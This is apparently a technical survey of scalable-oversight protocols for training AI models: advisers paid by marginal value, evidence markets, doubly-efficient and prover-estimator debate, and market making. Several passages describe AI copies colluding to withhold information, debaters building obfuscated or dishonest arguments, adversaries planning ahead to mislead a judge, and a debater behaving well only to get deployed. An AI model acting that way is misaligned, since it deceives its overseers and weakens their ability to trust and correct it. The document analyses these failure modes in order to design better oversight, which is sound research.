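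The remark about the weather may be true, but the adviser that made it loses for leaving out the passport, which it also knew about. This penalty would be harsh on an adviser that knew only one fact. Here, though, all the advisers know the same things, and it encourages them to give all the relevant facts at once.

The totals differ for a related reason. When the marginal value rewards are added up, the intermediate beliefs cancel, leaving only the improvement from the first belief to the last. Swinging the judge's belief back and forth adds nothing to the total, although one adviser can still gain from a swing at another's expense.

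Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present their scheme as generalising *AI safety via market making* to tasks beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Its overall structure fits that description, but the rewards differ. Market making's reward for a free-text adversary and the marginal value reward both average log(new belief/old belief) over the possible answers, but the first weights the average by the new forecast and the second by the final belief. This difference would disappear if the predictor were perfect, but during training it is not, and misleading arguments can earn large rewards.

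### What the advisers say at equilibrium

If each adviser anticipates what the others will do, the first one wants to send a message that no other adviser can profit from adding to. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call such a message inextensible, and base the idea on the irrefutable arguments that win a debate.

A new message *extends* the earlier ones if the judge, after reading it, thinks it improved the decision by at least its price. Silence has to be excluded because its price is zero, so it would always meet this condition. The first message, x₁, is *inextensible* if every x₂ that extends it can be followed by some x₃ that extends both, such that the three messages together are inextensible. This definition is recursive, but the chain has to end somewhere. In the simplest case, no message extends x₁. Otherwise, every x₂ that extends x₁ has an answer x₃ after which either no message extends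 the first three or every message that does can be answered in the same way.

Their theorem describes the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every adviser makes its best move at every point, including points that the game never reaches. At this equilibrium:

- the first message is inextensible;
- every later adviser stays silent;
- the first adviser chooses, from all the inextensible messages, the one that the judge values most on reading it.

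The proof works backwards. Silence always earns zero, so a later adviser speaks only if it expects a positive reward after everyone else has replied. If the first message is inextensible, the second adviser has no such reply and stays silent, as do all later advisers for the same reason. The first adviser's final reward is then the value the judge immediately sees in its message, so it picks the message that maximizes this value.

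The first adviser would not choose a message that others can extend, because it has the same information and could have included the addition in its own message and collected that reward too. The printed proof gives a different reason, that the second adviser would then have a profitable move, which contradicts the equilibrium. That is not enough, because the second adviser could just make the move without contradicting anything.

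In the fact-checking example, the claim alone is not inextensible, because another adviser can earn 0.092 by supplying the context. If the first adviser gives both the claim and the context, nobody has anything to add, and that adviser earns 0.044. This is much less than the 0.311 a naive buyer would have paid for the claim, but more than the adviser would get from staying silent or from making the claim and having it corrected.

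After successful training, the user would need only a single message from the first adviser. As in debate, the other players matter because they might have replied.

### Collusion among the advisers

Unlike two debaters, whose rewards are zero-sum, these advisers can gain jointly by cooperating, because their total reward depends on how much the judge thinks the decision has improved. In the fact-checking example, that total is 0.311 if no one mentions the context and 0.044 if someone does, so two advisers who could divide their rewards would do better to leave it out.

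This is why Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want to leave the number of advisers open. With any fixed number, the advisers could all agree on whatever earns them the most in total. If another adviser can always join, that agreement is risky, because the newcomer could supply the context, collect 0.092, and turn the first adviser's reward into a loss of 0.047.

The argument works only if a new adviser will break the agreement. All the advisers are copies of one model, so if training has led that model to protect the group's total reward, the next copy will probably protect it too. The stopping rule makes collusion easier, because the process ends as soon as one adviser stays silent, and a colluding adviser could do so while there is still something worth saying. Trainers could ask several more copies before stopping, but that takes more compute and doesn't help if every copy keeps to the agreement.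 The theorem avoids the problem by assuming that each adviser maximises only its own reward.

### True information that costs too much to defend

Even without collusion, the advisers may fail to tell the judge what it most needs to know. Ideally, the first adviser would choose the most valuable message given all the information the model has. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this ideal with "extrapolated volition", meaning here what the judge would want if it were as well informed as the model. The theorem guarantees only the message that the judge values most among those that can survive replies, and they give an example where that message differs from the ideal one.

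The judge has to choose between option 0 and option 1. The better option is worth 1 and the other is worth nothing. At first, option 0 looks better. The advisers could reveal three pieces of information:

- I₁ shows that option 1 is better;
- I₂ refutes I₁, so option 0 looks better again;
- I₃ refutes I₂, so option 1 looks better after all.

Option 1 really is better, even in light of everything the model knows. I₁ and I₂ are cheap, but I₃ costs 100.

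If the first adviser reveals I₁, the second can reveal I₂ and earn about 1 for apparently correcting a mistake, while the first loses about 1. A third adviser could restore the correct answer by revealing I₃, but none will, because doing so would gain it 1 and lose it 100. The first adviser therefore stays silent, and the judge makes the wrong choice.

Obfuscated arguments create a similar problem, because finding the step that would expose them takes more effort than anyone can put in. If the price of a message includes the effort needed to produce it, the marginal value reward makes this problem easier to describe but doesn't solve it.

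Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest measuring how bad the outcome can get. They hope to prove a bound of this form, where x* is the message sent at equilibrium, V(x) is the value of a message given everything the model knows, and S is the allowed shortfall:

V(x*) ≥ max V(x) − S

The shortfall S would depend on the cost of defending the correct information. Researchers could then compare oversight protocols and prefer the one with the smaller S. They have not proved such a bound. In their example, the cost of defence is 100, but the judge loses only 1 by choosing the wrong option. A guarantee that the loss will not exceed 100 is true but almost useless, so a good measure would have to take the stakes into account.

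### Settling a market on submitted evidence

The marginal value reward, like market making, depends on the judge's final belief. *Evidence Markets* seeks a firmer basis for rewards. It describes a prediction market in which traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, and the evidence can decide which bets pay out. The design is for human or automated traders rather than for training a model, but it addresses the same problem of rewarding many contributors without an answer key.

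Ordinary prediction markets have to wait for an event that everyone can observe. An earlier alternative, the self-resolving market, has a fixed chance of closing after each report and scores all previous reports against the last one. The last trader's opinion becomes the standard, much as the judge's opinion does in market making. An evidence market instead uses material that outsiders can inspect.

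The running example is a market on the question of which language model is best at some task. A piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly. The market closes once it has collected K pieces, then picks the winner by a lottery that favours models with more support. If θᵢ is the fraction of the evidence supporting model *i*, the probability that it wins is proportional to exp(θᵢ/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the lottery favours the leader.

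Suppose the market collects 100 questions, of which model A answers 70 correctly and model B answers 50. A wins with probability 0.88 at a temperature of 0.1, but only 0.60 at a temperature of 0.5.

The rule is this blunt because traders can influence the result. A trader who has bet on A and knows five questions that A gets wrong has a reason to keep them secret. The paper proves that if a trader holds a fraction *w* of the evidence needed to close the market, withholding some of it changes the trader's forecast by at most w/τ in total across the models. For a trader with five of the 100 questions, the limit for each of the two models is 0.05 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.25 at a temperature of 0.1. The organiser therefore has to accept a more random result to make withholding less worthwhile. The paper argues that, as long as the traders have handed over their evidence, the organiser can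 ignore the lottery once the market closes and look at which model did best.

Traders also receive a payment for submitting evidence. Under the usual logarithmic rule, a trader who changes the market's forecast from q to q′ gets β(log q′ − log q), using the probabilities of whatever outcome wins. With β = 1, and with the judge's final belief in place of the winning outcome, the expected payment is exactly the marginal value reward in the Bali table. The new feature is that β falls as the quality of the evidence in the market rises. The trader's payoff becomes:

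β_new log q′ − β_old log q

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a smaller β brings the trader's score closer to zero. A trader who submits evidence and repeats the current forecast therefore never loses money. The expected payment for evidence is the fall in β multiplied by the entropy of the trader's forecast, a measure of its uncertainty. If good evidence lowers β by 1, the trader's expected payment is about 0.69 when two outcomes are equally likely, but only 0.20 when one of them has a probability of 0.95. The organiser's total loss cannot exceed the starting value of β times log *n*, where *n* is the number of possible outcomes.

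The main result depends on how the market settles. If an outside event settles the market, traders do best by submitting all their evidence and reporting their true beliefs. If the evidence settles it, traders can still gain by withholding some of their evidence, but the organiser can make that gain as small as it likes by raising the temperature. In this second case, the beliefs they truthfully report are about who will win the lottery, which may differ from what they think about the models.

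Collusion weakens this guarantee. The bound depends on how much evidence one trader holds, so ten traders who each have five of the 100 questions count as a single trader with fifty if they act together. At a temperature of 0.5, the largest possible change for each model rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

The proofs also assume that traders may hide evidence but cannot fabricate it, and that evidence costs nothing to acquire. The paper proposes using a language model as a gatekeeper to keep out false or irrelevant submissions. Other traders cannot do this job because they would approve only evidence that helps their own bets. They can challenge the gatekeeper's decision by staking money and submitting a written counterargument, but they lose the stake if the decision stands. The paper acknowledges that the gatekeeper remains a central point of failure.

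Another problem arises when an outside event settles the market. In that case, the paper measures the quality of evidence by how far it moves the gatekeeper's own forecast, using the same KL measure as the free-text adversary in market making. The proof requires that submitting more evidence never lowers a trader's quality score. The paper says the KL measure meets this requirement because it cannot be negative, but that only ensures that no submission lowers the market's running total, which doesn't establish the same for each trader's score.

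The fact-checking example does not meet the requirement. If the gatekeeper starts at 0.1, the misleading claim alone scores 0.311, while the claim and its context together score 0.044. A trader who knows both would earn more by submitting only the claim.

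## Argument trees and hidden errors: doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate

Rewarding advisers for what they add does not help with obfuscated arguments, because nobody can find the error. Two later versions of debate change how the opponent deals with such an error. In doubly-efficient debate, the first debater writes out every step, so the opponent can check them all. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent can reply with probabilities without having to name the wrong step.

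### A factor that nobody can find

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Let x be the product of two very large random primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that x is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but the test does not reveal those factors. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and RSA encryption relies on this difficulty.

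Suppose x is the product of two different primes, and Alice falsely claims that x is prime. In naive recursive debate, she divides the range from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, because only the smaller prime lies in that range. Bob has to choose one claim to dispute, and he knows that one is false but can only guess which. Alice then divides the interval he chose into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. Once he guesses wrong, everything Alice still has to defend is true.

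Barnes and Christiano use a similar example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Narrowing its possible factors down to a single number would take about 308 rounds, and Bob's chance of guessing correctly in every round would be about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she can build the argument without knowing.

They doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob could present the result of a primality test along with a proof that the test works. Alice could reply that his proof must contain a mistake she can't find, but mistakes in such a proof are much easier to find than the factors of x. If she can't point to one, the judge has some reason to think there isn't one. Cases are harder when the honest and dishonest arguments look alike, as they did in the physics debates.

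### Writing out every step

One solution is to ban arguments that are too long for the opponent to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses the example of a model that drafts laws or contracts, in which misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Every passage has to be right, but having an expert read the whole document for each training example would cost too much.

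Their simplest protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes out her whole argument as a series of small steps, each of which a person could check.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and points to the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines. If the step is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her steps is wrong. Bob can find an error by checking every step, which takes him about as long as doing the task himself. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with limited computing power. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

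Alice could not use her interval argument under these rules, because for RSA-2048 she would have to write out checks of around 10³⁰⁸ possible factors. An honest debater could write out the Miller–Rabin calculation and the proof behind it, because both are short.

Recursion alone does not cause the problem. The 2024 paper also includes a recursive protocol in which Alice states the intermediate result halfway through a long calculation and Bob picks the half that contains a mistake. Bob can choose correctly because he can run the whole calculation himself.

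People do not always agree about whether a step is correct, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. For each step, Alice states the probability that a randomly chosen person would accept it. Each debater then supplies a random number, and the protocol combines the two numbers to decide whether the step counts as accepted, so neither debater controls the result. Bob can stop the debate whenever he thinks one of Alice's probabilities is wrong, and the judge then polls people about that step.

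For example, suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one study out and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

This version works well only if small errors in the probabilities have a small effect on the conclusion. This is true when the conclusion is an average over many yes-or-no answers, but not when it depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, because changing a single answer reverses the result.

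The main limitation is that Alice must write out an argument that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time. For the large software change described earlier, she would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This loses the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that the debaters expand only the part they disagree about. The 2024 paper left open whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy without writing out the full argument.

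### Letting the opponent be unsure

Prover-estimator debate brings recursion back. Brown-Cohen and Irving presented it in June 2025 in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, an AI Alignment Forum post that links to a preprint. In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem that Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun had found and fixed. The error came from the preprint's definition of stability.

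In the revised protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, judges how likely each subclaim is to be true.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no at random using Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
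3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one of these combinations at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case. It compares the result with the probability Bob gave the claim earlier. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she named and loses if it is in the opposite direction.
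5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the players return to step 2.
6. Once the claim is small enough, the judge decides it directly. The protocol compares the verdict with Bob's last probability and rewards Alice by the same rule.

Alice's reward in each round is:

rᵏ · a · (v − p)

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The value of a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The round number k counts down to 0, and r is a number below 1, so the rewards grow as the debate approaches the judge. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

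Prover-estimator debate requires Alice to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, whereas naive recursive debate requires Bob to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If neither of them can locate an error, Alice cannot show that Bob's probabilities are wrong.

### One false claim in ten

For example, suppose Alice again claims that x is prime and splits the possible factors into ten intervals. To keep the example short, assume that after two splits the judge can check a claim directly.

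Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and says the probability that x is prime is 0. Alice gets no opening reward, because her answer doesn't match. After the first split, Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each claim a 0.9 probability of being true. Since x is composite in every combination of true and false claims he considers possible, this agrees with his opening estimate, and Alice earns nothing.

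She then picks an interval and says that 0.9 is too low. Nine times out of ten the interval has no factor, so Bob's estimate is off by 0.1. When she splits the interval into ten smaller ones, Bob says there is a 0.9 chance that all the new claims are true and a 0.1 chance that exactly one is false, so each has a probability of 0.99. These estimates still imply 0.9 for the larger interval, so Alice again gains nothing on average.

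Finally, she picks one of the smaller intervals and says that 0.99 is too low. In 99 cases out of 100, the judge finds no factor and she earns 0.01. In the remaining case, the judge finds the factor and she loses 0.99. Her average reward is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99, which is zero.

Alice would have done better by answering "composite" and collecting the opening reward. She could gain from her false answer only by choosing factor-free intervals more often than chance, which would require some idea of where the factor is.

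### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

Equal probabilities work in this example because Alice has no information about which claim is false. In general, she may have partial information, so Bob needs probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth.

Suppose it rains on 90% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain. Nobody can profit by betting against all those forecasts, but somebody who notices that it rains on only 70% of the Mondays among them could profit by betting against rain on those Mondays. Bob's probabilities similarly have to be accurate enough that Alice can't gain, on average, from any pattern of this sort that she is able to exploit.

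The proof fixes Alice's strategy and constructs a Bob to play against it. Bob starts by giving every combination of subclaims the same probability. If some test based on Alice's answers reveals a difference between his probabilities and the truth, the construction uses online gradient descent to reduce the difference, then looks for another test. Only a limited number of these adjustments are needed. Bob's final strategy consists of them, so he needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice.

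Alice's reward in each round is itself one of these tests. If she could earn more than a small amount on average, her choices would reveal a difference between Bob's probabilities and the truth. The soundness theorem therefore states that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most:

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

Here d is the number of splits, ρ measures how sensitive an honest argument may be to errors, and η is a margin that Bob can reduce with more computing power. The protocol sets r = 1/ρ, so the first term is the opening reward multiplied by how often Alice is right.

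Nobody could run this construction, because every adjustment requires knowing the right answers. It proves that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would find him. The researcher Jacob Pfau raised this as a possible objection in the discussion under the 2025 post. The number of subclaims also has to stay small. With ten subclaims, Bob must assign probabilities to 1,024 combinations, and each extra one doubles that number. The guarantee covers only Alice's average payoff over many questions, so she may still profit from lying on some of them.

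### Why honest arguments need some slack

Bob's method for resisting a false argument can also work against a true one. Suppose Alice's main claim is true and depends on ten true subclaims. Bob dishonestly gives the main claim a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that he doesn't know which, so he gives each a probability of 0.9. His probabilities are consistent, and he is wrong about each subclaim by only 0.1. He gave the same reply honestly to the false claim that x was prime.

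The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to meet a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ × ε.

The value of ρ depends on how the subclaims support the main claim. If the probability of each of ten true subclaims drops from 1 to 0.9 and the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are true falls to about 0.35, but the probability that at least six are true is still 0.998.

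The revised definition does not assume independence, so it has to allow for the most damaging combination of errors. If exactly one of the ten subclaims is always false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, each has a probability of 0.9 but the probability that all ten are true is 0. For an argument that needs six of the ten, the worst case is that a random group of five subclaims fails together 20% of the time. Each subclaim still has a probability of 0.9, and the main claim has a probability of 0.8. Therefore, ρ is 10 for the argument that needs every subclaim and 2 for the one that needs six.

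Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether most of the scientific literature supports a drug. If two-thirds of the studies find that the drug works, ρ is 4. They argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements.

Stability limits how quickly Bob can hide a lie. Each time Alice splits a claim, he can shrink his error by at most a factor of ρ, and the protocol compensates by multiplying the rewards by ρ. An honest Alice follows the subclaim on which Bob is most wrong.

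The table shows a debate with two splits about a true claim, where each claim needs six of its ten subclaims to be true. Bob first gives the main claim a probability of 0. He then gives the subclaims the highest probabilities consistent with his previous estimate.

| Stage | Weight of reward | Bob's probability for the current claim | Value compared with it | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
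| Opening | 0.125 | 0 | Alice's answer, "yes" | 0 |
| First split | 0.25 | 0 | 0, from his subclaim estimates | 0 |
| Second split | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50, from his subclaim estimates | 0 |
| Judge's check | 1 | 0.75 | 1, the judge's verdict | 0.25 |

An honest Bob would have lost only the opening reward of 0.125, so lying doubled his loss. Returning to the truth after the first split would not have reduced it, because his subclaim estimates would then have implied a probability of 1 for the main claim, and Alice would have earned 0.25 immediately.

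The completeness theorem guarantees that an honest Alice earns an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however much computing power Bob has. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and she needs only one ρ-stable way of splitting the claim, even if her other possible arguments are unstable.

### What happens at equilibrium

If Alice is right about every question, she can therefore earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. If she is right about only 90% of them, a good enough Bob can limit her to 0.9/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small margin. So she does better by giving correct answers, as long as Bob responds well.

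Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this as a result about Stackelberg equilibria. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other player will choose the best reply. Alice has to be the leader because the soundness proof constructs Bob's strategy for a particular Alice. They prove that at every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a target the trainers choose. If ε is 0.01, she is right more than 95% of the time.

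The theorem requires that Alice's knowledge of the subclaims fall short on no more than ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, and the same limit applies to unstable arguments. With ε at 0.01, ρ at 2 and ten splits, each limit is about one question in 200,000. Real training data is unlikely to meet that standard, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that the incentives point in the right direction than as a prediction of how accurate a trained model would be.

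The researchers recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice during training, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. They also suggest using Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked. If she cannot find stable arguments that she knows how to defend, her payoff should fall below the theorem's threshold.

### The cases Barnes thinks are still unsolved

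Elizabeth Barnes discussed the protocol with Irving under the 2025 post. She was impressed by the technical work but thought the paper's title, "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate", was a bit misleading. In her view, the protocol did not solve the examples she and Christiano had originally described and should not greatly change anyone's opinion about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

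Barnes said the original difficulty was rejecting obfuscated arguments without also rejecting long honest ones. Prover-estimator debate still rejects honest arguments if they are unstable, and Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge in the post that they have not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving told Barnes he agreed with her assessment.

Barnes also pointed out that the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. That was true of the 2025 definition, which she read as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. The revised definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ, which lets long proofs qualify, but Alice earns very little for them. If each split divides a proof of T steps in half, ρ is 2 and the debate needs log₂ T splits,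 which guarantees an honest Alice only 1/(2T), or one part in two million for a million-step proof. Bob's margin η has to be even smaller, which requires more computing power, and the protocol loses its advantage over writing out the whole proof.

Supporting each judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote can make an argument more stable. The preprint's other main result was that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough such evidence. But asking the judge more questions cannot establish that the evidence is independent. Ten news reports that all repeat the same source count as one piece of evidence, and someone has to know that they share a source.

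The revised paper still states this theorem in terms of the old definition, with a ρ of 1/2. The theorem does not hold as written under the new definition, where ρ must be at least 1 if changing some group of subclaims would reverse the main claim, because those subclaims could all be wrong together with probability ε. The basic idea of using more evidence still holds, since an argument that needs six of ten subclaims is much more stable than one that needs all ten.

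Barnes hoped that obfuscated arguments would be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But honest debaters can't always find a compact argument. For example, a model that learns to translate a language without any translated examples may translate a sentence correctly without having a short argument for its translation that a person could follow.

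Alternatively, a better protocol might recognise when the debaters could find an error if one existed. In the primality example, they understand enough mathematics to see quickly whether a step in the proof of the Miller–Rabin test is false, but they have no similar way to tell which interval contains a factor. A protocol that could distinguish these situations would let the judge trust some long arguments that are not stable.

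Irving said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and to build datasets that test for obfuscation, because later debate experiments had been too underpowered to detect it. Pfau proposed debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which the debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

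Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. In the interval example, an Alice who had chosen the two primes herself could avoid the false claim and earn 0.01 every time. Irving replied that the protocol assumes both players have similar abilities and knowledge, as two copies of the same model would. Letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given would also help. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee no longer holds.

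### Checking a model without an opponent

Two more recent proposals remove the opponent, so they don't need evenly matched players. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Prover-estimator debate does not assume that Bob is truthful, since he only tries to win, but it does assume that his abilities are similar to Alice's and that training teaches him to play well.

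Chen and colleagues consider tasks whose results do not change if a small fraction of the human judgements behind them are wrong. If a result is false, more than that fraction of the judgements the model relied on must be wrong, so a judge can catch it by checking a random sample. For example, if more than 5% of the judgements must be wrong, a judge who checks 60 at random will find an error at least 95% of the time.

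The model must not be able to change its answers after it learns which judgements the judge wants to check. Chen and colleagues therefore make it send checksums, which are short summaries of its answers, at the start. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient method, in which the judge returns the model to a saved state before each question. This method resembles cross-examination in debate, and it fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the judge does not rewind.

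These methods work only if a random search would have found the errors, a condition Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. They cannot help with an argument that a single hidden error would overturn. In the RSA-2048 example, a random sample of the possible factors would almost certainly miss the one that matters. Chen and colleagues suggest making results more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking a majority vote. As with the independent evidence in prover-estimator debate, this helps less when everyone makes the same mistake.

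### The estimator and the market-making predictor

Bob's role is similar to the predictor's in market making. Both give probabilities and do worse when an opponent exposes an error in those probabilities, but the two protocols define an error differently.

Market making scores the predictor against the judge's final belief. Prover-estimator debate instead compares Bob's probability for a claim with his own probabilities for its subclaims. It uses the judge's opinion only once, on a claim small enough to check, and the judge never has to form a view of the main question. After training, the user gets answers from Alice rather than from Bob, the predictor's counterpart, whose role is to keep Alice from gaining reward with false answers.

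These differences matter when an argument contains an error that nobody can find. Bob may be able to tell that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, as happens after he runs the Miller–Rabin test. He can express this by giving the conclusion a probability of 0 and each of its ten parts 0.9. The predictor may have the same information, but Hubinger's rules do not reward it for reporting it. The rest of this comparison is an inference from those rules rather than a published result.

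Suppose a judge reads 100 long arguments that all look equally convincing, of which 70 are sound and 30 are obfuscated. If the judge knows these proportions but cannot tell the arguments apart, its final belief in each conclusion should be 0.7. Even if the predictor can identify the 30 false conclusions, it minimises its loss by forecasting 0.7 for all 100.

The adversary would not correct this, because it cannot find the errors either. Warning the judge that some step must be wrong would not change the judge's belief, because the judge has already allowed for that possibility. Quoting the predictor would not obviously help, since its answer to "Is this argument sound?" is also a forecast of the judge's belief. The forecasts would stop changing, and the training program would treat the question as settled.

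Market making should do better on the primality example itself, because the adversary can present the Miller–Rabin test and the judge may accept it. The difficulty arises when neither side has a short argument.

Neither method corrects for a consistently biased judge. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the 2025 post, gave the example of people who rate any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice could then choose subclaims on which the judge's opinions contradict each other, and Bob would lose whether he agreed with the judge or stayed consistent. Irving replied that a bias like this could make the result unsafe even if people checked every branch of the argument in full.

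If the arguments are unstable, Bob can spread doubt over the 70 sound ones as easily as over the obfuscated ones, so prover-estimator debate gives Alice little reason to offer any of them. Market making would instead give all 100 conclusions a probability of 0.7, including the 30 that the predictor may know are false.

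## Does rewarding changes of mind lead to the truth?

The predictor in market making forecasts the judge's final belief, which depends on what the adversary chooses to tell the judge. Hubinger's rules reward the adversary for moving the forecast. Both the idea of rewarding information this way and the doubts about it predate his proposal.

### Paying an informant nobody trusts

In Katja Grace's *how to buy a truth from a liar*, a buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow some plan. An informant knows much of the evidence but may show only part of it, and could probably make a case for either answer. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real but cannot tell what is missing. Grace suggests paying the informant every time the buyer changes their mind within an agreed period.

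Suppose the buyer currently believes "no" but would believe "yes" after seeing everything. The informant can hand over the remaining evidence and collect one more payment. An informant who wants as much money as possible will therefore not stop while the buyer holds the wrong answer. The informant may still hide some evidence, but only if it would not change the buyer's conclusion.

The buyer might cheat by refusing to admit that they changed their mind. Grace proposes that the buyer commit in advance to an action or a bet that follows from whatever they officially believe when the period ends. Market making avoids this problem because the training program measures the change in the predictor's forecast and doesn't rely on anyone to report it.

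According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate paper, examined Grace's scheme and eventually rejected it. He objected that an informant who thinks ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to earn more. For example, if a buyer leaned very slightly towards "no" and an informant had 100 small, equally strong facts on each side, the informant could alternate between the sides, collect 200 payments and leave the buyer with the same belief they started with.

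### Why the adversary must not plan ahead

Market making rewards the adversary for the size of each shift in the forecast, so its total reward is the sum of all the shifts, in either direction. Moving the forecast from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a reward of 0.6, while moving it to 0.8, back to 0.2 and up to 0.8 again gives 1.8.

An adversary can produce the longer path without lying. Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, and the adversary knows two facts that support "yes" and one that supports "no". Each fact changes the odds by a factor of 16, so a judge who knew all three would give "yes" a probability of 0.8. The table assumes the forecast follows the judge's current belief, as it might early in training.

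| Adversary's messages | Path of the forecast | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| All three facts together | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Both "yes" facts, then the "no" fact | 0.2 → 0.985 → 0.8 | 0.97 |
| One "yes" fact, the "no" fact, the other "yes" fact | 0.2 → 0.8 → 0.2 → 0.8 | 1.80 |
| One "yes" fact, then the "no" fact | 0.2 → 0.8 → 0.2 | 1.20 |

With three rounds, an adversary that plans ahead will reveal one fact at a time. The judge still ends at 0.8, as Grace's argument implies, but only after all three. With two rounds, the adversary gets the most reward by following the plan in the last row. The judge ends at 0.2, and the adversary never reveals the fact that would have corrected this.

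An adversary with per-step myopia, which cares only about the reward for the current round, behaves better here. It causes the largest change in the first round by revealing both facts for "yes", and in the second by revealing the fact for "no". The judge reaches 0.8 in two rounds. Hubinger expects that a myopic adversary should generally reveal at once everything that pushes in its chosen direction.

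The adversary does not gain by splitting up evidence that all points the same way. Under the yes-or-no rule, two steps of 0.3 earn the same as one step of 0.6. Under the free-text rule, one jump from 0.2 to 0.8 earns 0.832, while ten equal steps over the same range earn 0.083 in total. The extra reward comes from reversals, which require evidence or persuasive falsehoods on both sides.

Hubinger sees the need for per-step myopia as an advantage, because debate needs a kind of myopia that he thinks is harder to verify. Debaters have to plan within a debate, since an early statement may prepare for a later one, but they should not plan beyond it, which is called per-episode myopia. Otherwise, a debater might behave well only to get itself deployed, as a predictor with longer-term goals might.

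To verify per-episode myopia, an overseer would have to work out how far ahead a debater plans. Hubinger says that for market making, the overseer only needs to detect whether the model plans over several steps at all. This may be easier, but writing one persuasive argument also takes planning, so the overseer still has to distinguish a model planning its current message from one preparing the next.

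### The coin-flip objection

Rohin Shah, who discussed the proposal with Hubinger for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that even myopic training would lead to the truth. In his main example, the question is how many of a large number of flipped coins landed heads. Both models can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time. The judge estimates the total by counting the heads seen so far and adding half the number of unseen coins.

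The judge counts an unseen coin as half a head, so each coin the adversary reveals raises the judge's estimate by 0.5 if it is heads and lowers it by 0.5 if it is tails.

Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 520 of them heads, and the adversary has ten rounds. The judge starts at 500 and can finish no higher than 505. If the adversary picks coins at random, the predictor's best opening forecast is 500.2, even though it knows the answer is 520. The predictor also cannot predict which coin will come next, so each one moves the forecast by nearly 0.5, and the adversary keeps earning rewards however well the predictor learns.

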